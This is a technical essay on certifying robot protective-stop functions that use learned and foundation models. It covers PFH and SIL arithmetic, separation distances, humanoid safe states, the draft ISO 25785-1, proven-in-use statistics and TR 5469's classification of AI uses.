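- The integrator has to enter the lowest air temperature that can occur. If the air is colder than the value entered, the sensor places people farther away than they are, by about 2% for every 10 °C.
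- Strong air flows, such as those from industrial fans, require written approval from Sonair.

The safety data also list a demand rate of four per hour. Workers in a packing hall might enter the zone far more often, and the integrator would then need to ask Sonair whether the certified figures still apply.

None of these conditions enters into the PFH, so the integrator has to check each of them separately.

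The sensor also shows how assessors can deal with a technology that existing tests do not suit. Wessling (2026), in *Sonair ADAR One 3D ultrasonic sensor is now safety-certified*, reports that IEC 61496 was written around light curtains and laser scanners and defines detection in optical terms. Ultrasonic detection depends instead on how well an object reflects sound. Sonair's chief executive, Knut Sandven, said the company worked out how to prove detection acoustically by using IEC 62998, a newer specification that does not assume a particular sensing technology. He added that certification depends more on rigour across the whole lifecycle than on the hardware figures, and that the final documentation ran to many thousands of pages.

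Sonair lists IEC 62998 in its *EU Declaration of Conformity*, which it signs on its own responsibility, but exida's certificate does not name the standard. An integrator who wants to know how the assessor judged the acoustic tests would therefore need the assessment report. Sonair could use acoustics to choose its test objects, because it is understood why foam, fur and sharp corners give weak echoes. The developer of a vision model largely lacks a comparable basis for choosing test cases.

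### Adding up failure rates to reach PL d

Suppose a laser scanner monitors the floor around a robot arm, a safety controller reads the scanner's output, and the arm's drive stops the motors. The protective stop needs all three to work, so the integrator adds their probabilities of dangerous failure per hour (PFH). One laser scanner listed by DirectIndustry has a PFH of 9 × 10⁻⁸. The figures for the controller and the drive are illustrative.

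| Part | PFH per hour |
|---|---|
| Laser scanner | 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Safety controller | 0.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Drive | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Whole protective stop | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

The total falls within the range for PL d and equals an average of one dangerous failure every four million hours, or about 457 years of continuous running. For the whole function to reach PL d, each part must also reach PL d itself. A PL c controller would limit the function to PL c, however small the total.

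If the integrator replaces the scanner with Sonair's sensor, the total rises to 3.1 × 10⁻⁷, still within PL d. If the robot needs six of these sensors to cover its surroundings, the total with the same controller and drive is 10.6 × 10⁻⁷, just outside PL d. The integrator might not have to count all six, though. If each sensor covers its own side of the robot, the function that protects someone approaching from the left depends on only the left-hand sensor. Someone has to define the function before calculating the total, and the component supplier cannot define it.

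### One certified arm, two separation distances

A protective stop of the right performance level can still come too late. The protective separation distance is how far a person must be from the robot when the system detects them, so that the robot comes to rest before they meet. For speed and separation monitoring it is:

S = vₕ × (Tᵣ + Tₛ) + vᵣ × Tᵣ + B + allowances

Here vₕ is the person's walking speed and vᵣ the robot's speed towards them. Tᵣ is the reaction time of the sensor and controls, Tₛ the time the robot then takes to stop, and B the distance it covers while stopping. The allowances cover a person's reach and errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

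In a hypothetical case, a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, an arm moves at 1.0 metre per second and the reaction time is 0.1 seconds. The arm stops in 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres with its original tool, but takes 0.6 seconds and 0.30 metres with a heavier one.

| | Original tool | Heavier tool |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks during reaction and stopping | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12 m |
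| Robot moves during reaction | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| Robot moves while stopping | 0.15 m | 0.30 m |
| Distance before allowances | 0.89 m | 1.52 m |

The heavier tool increases the required zone by 0.63 metres, or 71%, although the scanner, controller and arm are the same certified products. Their suppliers' claims still hold, provided that the new tool is within the arm's rated load, but the integrator's claim does not. If the zone stays at 0.89 metres and the arm slows evenly, the arm and the person collide about a quarter of a second into the stop, with the arm still moving at more than half a metre per second. The integrator has to enlarge the zone, slow the arm or put up a fence.

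A new version of a robot policy could have the same effect as the new tool. If fine-tuning makes the robot move faster or pick up heavier boxes, its stopping distance changes, unless a separate safety function limits its speed and the integrator has allowed for the heaviest load. The model's developer would not know that the packing hall has only a metre to spare.

The integrator's settings for a certified sensor also affect how much distance the robot needs. Sonair's sensor responds in 112 milliseconds at its fastest setting and 539 at its slowest. With a controller that takes 25 milliseconds, as in Sonair's examples, the arm with its original tool would need 0.99 metres at the fastest setting and 2.10 metres at the slowest. Integrators may still have good reason to choose a slower setting, because it can require several detections in a row before the output switches off, so a single false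 echo does not stop the robot. Sonair warns that frequent false stops may lead operators to bypass the sensor.

The allowances can add more to the zone's depth than the distance the person walks. In Sonair's example, a person walks towards a stationary robot arm that needs 0.15 seconds to stop. The person covers 0.46 metres in the total response time of 0.287 seconds. Sonair then adds 0.85 metres because the person could reach through the zone with an arm, and about 0.15 metres for the sensor's inaccuracies. The zone is therefore 1.46 metres deep.

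The walking speed of 1.6 metres per second is based on the assumptions in ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards, that everyone present is at least 14 and that nobody approaches by running, jumping or falling. For driverless trucks, Sonair's example under ISO 3691-4 leaves out the person's speed, on the assumption that trained staff will not run towards the truck or jump into its path. A truck travelling at 0.3 metres per second then needs a zone of only 0.45 metres before allowances. The same truck and sensor would need a larger zone in a shop, where children might run.

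### Robots that can fall when the power goes off

The calculations so far assume that a stopped robot is safe. Most robot arms have brakes that hold them in place when the power goes off, so suppliers design components to switch off when something goes wrong. Sonair's sensor, for example, switches off its output when it loses power, finds an internal fault or receives an invalid input. If that output cut power to the motors of a two-legged robot, a loose cable could make the robot fall on the person the sensor was meant to protect.

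The failure figures from component certification depend on the robot in which the component is used. A broken wire that removes motor torque may count as a safe failure on an arm with brakes, but it can be dangerous on a humanoid. An integrator who copied the arm's safe failure fraction into the humanoid's safety calculation would overstate how often faults are harmless.

In September 2026 the American company Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid that uses a different safe state. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that earlier Digit models had to work behind physical barriers. Digit 5 uses sensors and AI algorithms to recognise when people are near, and stops or sits if necessary to avoid a collision. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the robot dropping to its knees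 when a person comes round a corner.

Kneeling is a sensible position to aim for because the robot has less far to fall. But the battery, motors, computer and balance software all have to keep working until the robot is kneeling, so they become part of the safety function and have to meet its performance level. If a learned model keeps the robot balanced on the way down, the integrator can't leave that model out of the protective stop, as it could with a robot arm, and has to show that the model works dependably.

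Kneeling also takes time. If the robot remained hazardous for two seconds after a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second would cover 3.36 metres, which is more than the 3 metres at which Sonair's sensor reliably detects a torso. Letting the robot fall at once would be quicker, but a robot 1.7 metres tall that falls flat can hit someone about 1.7 metres from its feet. The integrator may need a longer-range sensor or a robot that moves more slowly when people are nearby.

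Gill-Lakhowal (2026) points out in *Physical AI Safety* that stopping a physical action midway can create its own risks, and suggests testing robots by withdrawing, at random moments, their permission to act. For a humanoid in a packing hall, the tests should cover lifting a box, turning and taking a step, because a posture that is stable with empty hands may be unstable when carrying 20 kilograms.

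### ISO 25785-1 and the missing standard for humanoids

Existing standards mostly do not cover these robots. IEEE (2025), the engineers' association, found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed or stable when it stands still. In its proposal for a new standard, ISO said that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, ISO 3691-4 excludes robots that balance actively, and ISO 13482 does not apply in industry. Researchers have not filled the gap either. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety, while fewer addressed standards.

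The new standard, ISO 25785-1, sets safety requirements for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, according to ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. These robots may have legs, wheels or another means of moving, with or without arms. The draft is meant to cover all significant hazards in intended use and in misuse that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee, except for listed special cases such as freezers, explosive atmospheres and molten metal.

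The standard covers only robots used in industrial environments, meaning workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so a packing hall would qualify but a shop would not. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control. On that wording, a humanoid could fall outside the standard while an operator steers it remotely to record training examples, and come within its scope once the trained model controls the robot.

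ISO 25785-1 is still a draft. ISO lists it at stage 30.20, which means the responsible committee is reviewing the text, and a wider vote and final approval are still to come. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would end in mid-2028. Work on a European version began in January 2026, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*. Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) cites a projection that companies will ship more than 50,000 humanoids in 2026, before the standard is due.

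ISO plans the same division as in ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot, and part 2 will cover its integration into applications. A company integrating a humanoid robot for packing can already buy a certified sensor, and in a few years may be able to buy a robot that meets part 1. Until part 2 exists, the company will have to work out how far people must stay from a robot that needs time to kneel, and justify that distance in its own risk assessment.

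## Whether a record of past use can stand in for certified development

The developers of foundation models did not follow IEC 61508, and neither did the developers of much conventional software that companies want to use in safety functions. The standard offers two routes for such software. Under Route 2S, a company claims that the software is proven in use, meaning its operating record shows how dependable it is. Under Route 3S, the company analyses and tests the finished software to supply the evidence that its developers never produced. Both routes would appeal to the packing robot's integrator, because neither requires NVIDIA or Alibaba to retrain its model under different rules.

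### What Route 2S demands

The 2010 text on software sent engineers to proven-in-use requirements in part 2 of the standard, which excludes software. The IEC addressed this in 2016 with a technical specification, IEC TS 61508-3-1. Under its rules and the checklist that CASS gives assessors, the integrator would have to show that:

- a description of the software covers its previous use and meets the standard's requirements for a software safety specification;
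- every part of the software stayed under configuration control throughout the period, and auditable records show how many copies were running;
- the combinations of inputs, sequences and timings expected in the new use also occurred in the old one, with the same relative frequency;
- the processor, memory and other hardware are identical, and so is the pattern of demands;
- the records of operation and faults are complete;
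- the failure rate calculated from those records meets the target for the SIL, with a stated level of confidence.

The specification allows these claims only for safety functions of SIL 1 or SIL 2. The packing robot's protective stop, at SIL 2, would fall just within the limit. The 2025 draft of the third edition moves the rules into the standard itself and adds requirements for SC 3 and SC 4. DPS's *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, a page from Albania's standards body, dates the final text to June 2026. The draft deals with AI only by referring to outside guidance, so it doesn't make the route any easier for learned models.

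Even a successful proven-in-use claim covers only systematic failure. Omron's *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software*, which reproduces guidance from the IEC, explains that such a claim cannot replace the limits on hardware architecture, the calculation of random failures or the rules on how the system responds to a detected fault. The integrator would still have to meet all three requirements for the robot's computer.

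### How closely the new use must match the old

The sources differ on how similar the two uses must be. CASS asks for a similar operational profile, meaning which inputs and conditions a component meets and how often. The guidance that Omron reproduces, based on the first edition, accepts conditions that are "sufficiently close" if analysis and testing cover the differences. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that the statistics are valid only if the inputs have an identical distribution in both uses.

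Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode. A particular combination of inputs switches the mode on, and the software then stops doing its normal job. The supplier's records don't contain this combination, because nobody counts maintenance as normal operation. If it occasionally arises at a new site, the software will occasionally fail there, even though the inputs otherwise match the old ones.

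This matters even if a foundation model has no hidden mode. Suppose a model misses a standing worker once in 10 million encounters and a crouching worker once in 100,000. It encounters five workers an hour in each of two halls, and every miss counts as a dangerous failure.

| | Hall A | Hall B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of workers crouching | 1% | 20% |
| Misses per encounter | 1.99 × 10⁻⁷ | 20.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
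| Misses per hour | 0.995 × 10⁻⁶ | 10.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Range | Just inside SIL 2 | Just outside SIL 1 |

Although the model is the same in both halls, a long record from hall A would mislead the owner of hall B unless somebody had recorded how often workers crouched and how the model handled them.

IEC TS 61508-3-1 warns that analogue inputs can make a proven-in-use claim difficult to demonstrate. A robot's camera, for example, will almost never produce the same image twice. The specification suggests dividing the inputs into classes, so an integrator could group images by light, distance and posture. But this only helps if the model treats all images in a class alike, and a reflective jacket might affect its output more than any property the integrator chose.

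### How many hours a SIL requires

Assume for now that the two uses match and that dangerous failures occur independently at a constant average rate λ. The chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). If that chance is 5% or less, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ:

e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t = ln 20 ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ

The upper limit of SIL 2 is one dangerous failure in a million hours, so the company needs 3 million hours without such a failure. A thousand robots running nonstop accumulate 24,000 hours a day and would reach that total in 125 days.

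| To support the upper limit of | Failure-free hours | Time with 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 (10⁻⁵ per hour) | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
| SIL 2 (10⁻⁶ per hour) | 3 million | 125 days |
| SIL 3 (10⁻⁷ per hour) | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| SIL 4 (10⁻⁸ per hour) | 300 million | 34 years |

Ladkin and Littlewood give the same number of hours, and 4.6 ÷ λ for 99% confidence. Real fleets would take longer, since 1,000 robots that each work 2,000 hours a year would need 18 months to reach 3 million hours. If the controller and drive in the earlier protective stop example use 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ of the SIL 2 allowance of 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, the model can have at most 8.4 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, and the requirement rises to about 3.6 million hours.

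A single dangerous failure raises the basic requirement from 3 million to about 4.7 million hours. The company can continue its count of hours only if it leaves the fault in place, because a corrected model is a new version.

### What happens when the model changes every month

If the developer replaces the model every month, each version gathers about 730,000 hours on the thousand robots. Without any failures, this supports a rate of:

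3 ÷ 730,000 ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

That is about four dangerous failures in a million hours, which is SIL 1. If each version is judged separately, the fleet could run for ten years without a dangerous failure and its record would still not support SIL 2. Collecting 3 million hours within a month would take about 4,100 robots.

The company might prefer to combine the operating hours of all versions. Twelve months would give 8.76 million hours, nominally enough for SIL 2. CASS allows a claim based on an unbroken series of releases only if it is justified quantitatively. For conventional software, engineers can often trace which modules an update affects and argue that the others behave as before. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, explain that developers cannot analyse the impact of retraining in such detail, so they must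 revalidate the whole system.

An integrator with its own copy of the weights can refuse updates and accumulate hours of use on one version, but it then misses any improvements, including better detection of people.

### Why billions of chat queries do not count

The developer of a base model might point to a much larger record, such as billions of queries from people using it as a chatbot. Hardly any of this would count towards a claim for a robot, because the model would be processing camera images and joint positions instead of typed questions about recipes and tax returns. If the robot's makers have also fine-tuned the model, the chatbot's record comes from a different set of weights.

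Failures are also largely missing from the record. Ladkin and Littlewood require every failure to be detected and recorded, with no false reports. A chatbot user who gets a wrong answer may not notice, or may close the window without reporting it. If users report only one in a thousand failures, the apparent failure rate is a thousand times too low.

There is also no agreed definition of a dangerous failure in a chat. A chatbot that gives the wrong medicine dose may cause harm, but the error can't be counted as a dangerous failure because no hazardous event has been specified for a general-purpose chatbot.

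Robot fleet logs can also miss dangerous failures. If the model fails to detect a worker who turns away in time, there is no accident and there may be no log entry. Three million hours without an injury could therefore still include dangerous failures.

The company needs an independent record of who was near the robot to find such misses. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a road trial that recorded vehicle data ten times a second together with video, which analysts later reviewed for false and missed alerts. They also point out that an intervention can hide what would have happened without it. If a robot stops and nobody is hurt, somebody still has to work out whether it would have hurt someone had it continued.

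### The classic limits on statistical evidence

Two 1993 papers explain how little testing can show about very dependable software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. With 10,000 copies running, the expected wait for one failure would be 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini examined the same problem in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Ladkin and Littlewood cite both papers for the finding that statistical evaluation alone is rarely enough, and they see significant obstacles to relying on testing alone from SIL 2 upwards.

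Butler and Finelli also tested the approach of fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six corrections. Extending the trend, they calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. A model developer who extrapolated from falling error rates across monthly releases would have a further problem, because retraining can make the model worse at something it previously did well.

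The packing robot's target is less extreme. Butler and Finelli reserve the term "ultrareliability" for rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour, which corresponds to SIL 3 and above, and they assumed testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of an expensive system. A robot manufacturer may have thousands of copies in commercial use. It could accumulate enough hours for SIL 2, so the more serious obstacles are the changing model, the mismatched profiles and the incomplete records.

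### Adding prior evidence

The rule of 3 ÷ λ ignores what an assessor already knows about the software. Bayesian methods include this knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities that the assessor assigns to the possible failure rates before seeing the operating record. But few assessors could justify a probability for every possible rate. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only a limited statement from the assessor, such as being 90% sure that the failure rate is below a certain value. The method then searches all the priors that fit the statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

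Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a model causes at most one dangerous failure in 10 million hours and wants to be 95% sure that it causes at most one in a million. The least favourable prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly one in 10 million and the other 10% just above one in a million. The odds that the model is good enough are therefore 9 to 1 at the start and have to reach 19 to 1. Failure-free hours are more likely with the better model, so the odds rise over time:

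9 × e^((10⁻⁶ − 10⁻⁷) × t) = 19, so t ≈ 830,000 hours

The thousand robots would need 35 days instead of 125, so a version replaced every month would almost qualify. But this saving depends entirely on the prior evidence. If the assessor is only 50% sure at the start, the requirement rises to about 3.3 million hours, which is more than under the simple rule.

For conventional software, some assessors base such a prior on the development process. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of a 90% confidence claim for software developed strictly to the rules for SIL 4, though they do not endorse the reasoning. A foundation model's developer cannot make even that argument. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which applied the method to autonomous vehicles, suggests basing the prior on verified aspects of the machine learning's behaviour, or on verification results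 for simpler subsystems that bring the vehicle to a stop. Results for such a subsystem would support confidence in the whole vehicle but would provide little evidence about the learned model on its own.

The method can also carry evidence from one version to the next. Littlewood and colleagues take an old system whose probability of failure per demand is known to be p, and an assessor who has confidence c that the new system is no worse. Before any testing of the new system, its expected probability of failure is at most:

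1 − (1 − p) × c

If the old version fails once in 1,000 demands and the assessor is 90% sure that the new one is no worse, the new version's probability of failure per demand could be as high as about 0.10. To bring that bound below 0.01, the assessor would have to be more than 99% sure. The bound is severe because it assumes that the new version, if worse, fails on every demand. Tests would soon make that assumption implausible, but they would have to be run afresh on the new version.

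*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an idea of how much an old record might count in new conditions. In its example, an unchanged vehicle moves from winter to summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios then replace about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. The paper leaves software updates to future work, so a robot company could not apply this ratio to a new version of its model.

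Salako and Muhammad examined a safety monitor that can fail in two ways, by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly. After a single failure, an assessor whose records don't distinguish the two may conclude that a modest further period without failures restores confidence. An analysis that separates the two kinds of failure can require about a thousand times as many failure-free decisions, and with weaker prior knowledge no number is enough. A robot company that logs only "detection error" could therefore be far too confident, even if it uses cautious statistics.

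Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that when test results may not be independent, favourable results can eventually reduce an assessor's confidence if it was not high enough at the start. This can happen because easy conditions tend to persist. If nobody in a hall crouches for three months, thousands of successful detections in a row may show only that conditions were easy.

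### Could proven in use suit learned components?

Morikawa and Matsubara include "proven in use" among five safety concepts for machine learning. Their argument is somewhat persuasive, because careful development does not guarantee that a learned model's outputs will be correct, and a record of operation shows what the model did. When they scored the five concepts for cost and difficulty, proven in use tied for the best total and needed no extra hardware.

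Relying on a record of past use received the worst possible score for retraining, which it does not allow. The software and the processor must stay exactly the same, and Morikawa and Matsubara mention a history of a year or longer. They conclude that these conditions could stop developers from improving their models quickly, and they prefer two other concepts, an assessed development process and a quantitative evaluation of the outputs.

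The route also treats the component less like a black box than their argument implies. IEC TS 61508-3-1 still requires a description that meets the standard's requirements for a safety specification, which foundation models generally lack. A frozen model with one narrow task would have the best chance. Suppose a company uses the same weights, camera and processor on a thousand identical robots, and the model only reports whether a person is within three metres. During the trial, a certified scanner protects the workers and helps reveal people the model missed. After a year or two, the company might have a credible case for SIL 1, and perhaps SIL 2, in halls with similar lighting, clothing and work. The record would cover only that detector, so a new robot policy built on the same base model would need its own.

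### What Route 3S would require

Route 3S is for software without enough operating history. According to CASS, the company needs a specification of what the software must do in its new application, as precise as for any other safety component of the same systematic capability. It must review and test all parts of the code, identify every credible way the software could fail, and protect against each. It must also show that functions the application does not need cannot interfere with the safety function. CASS suggests removing these functions, disabling them, separating them from the rest, or testing extensively for interference.

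An engineer who assesses an operating system this way can leave out the printer driver. The vision-language model inside GR00T N1.7 can answer questions about pictures, which the packing robot does not need, but the company cannot remove that ability by deleting a file, because the same weights contribute to many abilities. The company could train a smaller model to copy only the useful behaviour, but the new model would need its own assessment.

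The integrator can partly disable the model's unneeded abilities by fixing the robot's written instruction, so that nobody can ask it for anything else, and by blocking outputs outside a permitted range. But those abilities remain in the weights. The model also still receives images from the camera, and if it can read, it might respond to words printed on a box.

Different programs on one computer can be kept separate. The draft third edition has an annex on separating them in memory and processor time, so that one program cannot overwrite another's data or delay it. These techniques could protect a safety controller from a model that runs beside it, but they cannot separate the model's needed abilities from its unneeded ones, because both use the same calculations.

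That leaves extensive testing, which can run faster than the robot works. With five encounters an hour, the SIL 2 limit allows one miss in 5 million encounters, so the company needs 15 million failure-free tests for 95% confidence. If a computer can replay a recorded encounter in a tenth of a second, it will finish in about 17 days. It is harder to collect 15 million independent encounters that represent the packing hall and to establish the right answer for each. Butler and Finelli warned that checking a program's answers often takes much longer than running it. Replaying recordings also tests only what the model detects. If the model also controls the arm, a recording can't show how a different movement would have changed what the camera saw next.

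If a detector's only output is "person" or "no person", the company could argue that an unneeded ability can do harm only by making that answer wrong. It would then not have to list everything else the model can do, if it had good evidence that the answers were reliable. A robot policy has no such simple output, so an unwanted ability could show up as almost any movement.

The requirement to review all parts of the code would remain. Reviewers could read the ordinary program that loads the model and runs its calculations, but the behaviour they need to judge comes mostly from billions of weights, and they could not tell from reading the weights whether the robot will stop for a crouching worker.

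## Where the standard's development requirements fail for learned models

A developer could avoid both routes by building its model to IEC 61508 from the start. Under part 3 of the standard, which covers safety software, engineers specify what the software must do, divide the design into modules, trace each requirement to the code that meets it, and test that code. TR 5469, a technical report reproduced by the Bureau of Indian Standards, assesses table by table which of part 3's techniques suit AI. Most of them work for the program that runs a neural network, but several of the most important don't work for its weights.

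### What existing rules still cover

A neural network consists of weights and a structure that determines how it calculates with them. TR 5469 compares the structure to a software library or a compiler, because the structure alone contains little knowledge about the task. Developers can therefore use existing methods to show that a computer carries out the calculations correctly.

The robot's inference code, which passes camera images through the network, is largely ordinary software such as C++ libraries. Developers can apply coding standards to it, inspect it and test every branch. Existing rules also cover the tools that turn a trained network into processor instructions. According to TR 5469, one such tool, NVIDIA's TensorRT, is certified. Off-the-shelf training software, such as TensorFlow, is harder to certify.

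The processor and memory that run a learned model need the same protection against random failure as those in any other safety computer. Engineers can test the effect of a memory fault by changing individual weights and checking whether the model's answers change. TR 5469 cites research that found deep networks fairly insensitive to such errors.

Many entries in the report's tables say only that a technique also applies to AI. This is limited encouragement, because the tables cover elements that developers can build and review under existing standards. Where entries distinguish the libraries from the trained model, they describe techniques such as coding standards as "very difficult" for the model.

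### Specification and traceability

Under IEC 61508-3, engineers write the specification before the design. They trace each requirement forward to the code and tests, and each piece of code back to a requirement. An assessor can then ask which lines of code make a robot stop when someone comes within three metres, and which tests cover those lines.

A neural network's training data and loss function (the formula that scores its errors during training) take the place of the specification, but they contain no separate statements that anyone could trace. TR 5469 gives the example of a seemingly clear requirement to detect every pedestrian on the road, which leaves open whether a person in a wheelchair counts. In the packing hall, the same question arises for a worker mostly hidden behind a box.

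Developers can still specify a network's output if they define it in measurable terms. IEC 61496 and IEC TS 62998, for instance, break person detection into requirements such as a certain number of pixels returning a value within a stated tolerance. Developers can trace such a requirement to its tests whatever technology produces the value, but they can't trace it to particular weights.

TR 5469 suggests linking the data to the hazard analysis instead. The developer checks that:

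- the data include every dangerous situation that the hazard analysis identified;
- the test data cover all reasonable variations of each situation;
- there are enough test data, and they are diverse enough;
- the results stay the same when an input changes in ways that a person would consider unimportant.

The second check soon becomes unmanageable. Suppose a team describes each test image by the worker's distance (6 values), posture (5), clothing (5), the lighting (4) and how much of the body is hidden (3). That makes 1,800 combinations, and a real hall would need more than five attributes. For applications with medium requirements, TR 5469 mentions pair-wise coverage, in which every pair of values from different attributes appears in at least one test. Thirty well-chosen images could achieve this, but they would include at most 30 of the 100 combinations of posture, clothing and lighting.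 The tests could therefore miss a failure that occurs only when a worker crouches in a dark jacket in dim light.

### Modules and test coverage

Modular design lets engineers put a protective measure in one part of the program and test it separately, but training does not produce such a part. If a developer adds 10,000 images of crouching workers to a network's training data to reduce one risk, nobody can identify the weights that now handle crouching and test only those. The new images may also make the network worse at detecting people on ladders. TR 5469 suggests replacing the usual limits on module size with limits on the number of nodes, connections or layers. A developer could apply these to a small network, but they would do little to make a model with billions of weights understandable.

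Structural test coverage measures how much of a program the tests have run. IEC 61508-3 lists 100% coverage of entry points, statements and branches, and a stricter measure that also requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome. In a conventional program, a special rule for objects less than 1.2 metres tall would have its own branch. If no test used such an object, the coverage report would show that the branch had not been run.

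A neural network typically has no such branches. Many networks perform the same multiplications and additions on every image and then replace negative results with zero. One picture of an empty hall may produce both positive and negative results, and so exercise every statement and branch in the inference code. Test coverage would then be 100%, even though no test image had included a worker. TR 5469 explains that this kind of testing is efficient for conventional software because the software's structure corresponds to some extent to the structure of the problem, and that most learned models lack this correspondence.

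Developers have other methods, though none replaces structural coverage. In metamorphic testing, they change an input in a way that should not affect the answer, such as mirroring the image of a worker. They can also search for small changes that do affect the answer and train the network on those examples. For some networks, they can prove that no change below a certain size alters the answer, but such proofs are hard to extend to large networks. Proofs about small changes to the pixels also don't show that the network recognises a worker in a posture missing from its training data.

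### Predictable behaviour

Most trained networks are deterministic, but their behaviour can look random because nobody can tell from the weights which images will cause errors. TR 5469 therefore proposes evaluating networks statistically. Tests can give a confidence interval for the error rate, but no hard upper limit. The test conditions also have to match those in use, as with a proven-in-use claim. TR 5469 also suggests including rare but dangerous events in the tests more often than they occur, so that their share reflects their risk. A team that does this has to correct for it when calculating the failure rate on site.

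Braband, of the rail company Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the certifier TÜV Rheinland, take the statistical approach further in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They would set aside part of the allowance for random dangerous failures to cover the AI's wrong answers. They would also require that the AI either classify its training data perfectly or have an error probability that the developer can calculate well.

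Their example is a system that sorts objects into two groups by a single number, which follows a normal distribution in each group. To apply this to the packing robot, suppose a detector gives workers an average score of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and reports a person whenever the score exceeds 5. With five encounters an hour:

| True standard deviation | Chance of missing a worker | Misses per hour | Range |
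|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| 1.1 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | Outside SIL 1 |

If the developer underestimates the standard deviation by about a tenth, the real failure rate is almost ten times the calculated one. Braband and Schäbe call their example academic because it assumes the true distribution is known. A foundation model's developer doesn't know the true distribution, so they would have to measure such small probabilities instead of calculating them.

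The proposal also counts a network's errors as random, although the standard usually treats software failures as systematic. Counting them as random makes it possible to calculate a failure rate, but every robot with the same weights may still fail to detect the same worker.

### The "not recommended" entry

Many engineers believe that the current edition of IEC 61508 advises against AI at SIL 2 and above. Sovrano and Masetti (2022) write in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* that the standard practically forbids AI in many critical infrastructures. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, says that the standard does not recommend AI above SIL 1.

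The entry behind this belief is narrower. It is a row headed "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" in part 3's table on software architecture, and it is marked "not recommended" for SIL 2 to SIL 4. The rows around it cover other ways for software to handle faults, such as retrying an operation or reconfiguring the system while it runs. According to part 7 of the standard, the row concerns AI that supports tasks such as predicting and correcting faults. An AI program that repaired a safety controller's memory after an error would fall under the entry, but a model that detects workers would not if the entry is read literally.

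Braband and Schäbe read the entry as an objection to AI that responds to a fault in the control system, because such a response would make the system unpredictable. On this reading, AI that is part of normal operation is a feature, not a response to a fault. Sovrano and Masetti point instead to the properties that the standard associates with the entry, including simplicity, predictable behaviour and a design that engineers can verify and test. These properties matter just as much for a model that detects people, so the broader reading has some justification even though the row's heading does not support it.

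Where the entry applies, a developer may still use a technique that is "not recommended" if the developer explains why and the assessor agrees. Even under the narrow reading, a learned detector still has to meet the requirements for specification, design and testing. TR 5469 notes that the standard's committee is reviewing the entry for future editions.

### TR 5469's classes and usage levels

TR 5469 does not give a single verdict on AI. It offers a grid that combines what the AI is used for with how well known methods can deal with it. The usage levels describe the first:

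| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and able to make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but unable to make decisions automatically, as in some diagnostics |
| B1 | Used only to develop the system, where the resulting function can make decisions automatically |
| B2 | Used only to develop the system, where the resulting function cannot |
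| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it |

The technology class describes how far existing functional safety standards cover the AI. In class I, developers can build and review the AI under those standards. In class II, the standards leave gaps, but developers can identify additional methods that close them. In class III, no known methods are sufficient.

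Existing standards apply to class I at every usage level and to all three classes at level D. Class II at levels A1 to C needs additional requirements. For class III at those levels, TR 5469 identifies no adequate set of methods. It also allows learning during operation only at level D, so a detector at level A1 could not adjust its weights while the robot works.

Here is how the grid might apply to four hypothetical uses on the packing robot:

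| Use | Level | Class | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formula, written and checked by an engineer, that sets a safe speed for the load | A1 | I | Existing standards apply |
| A small neural network that looks for brake wear as part of the safety system's diagnostics | A2 | Probably II | Additional requirements |
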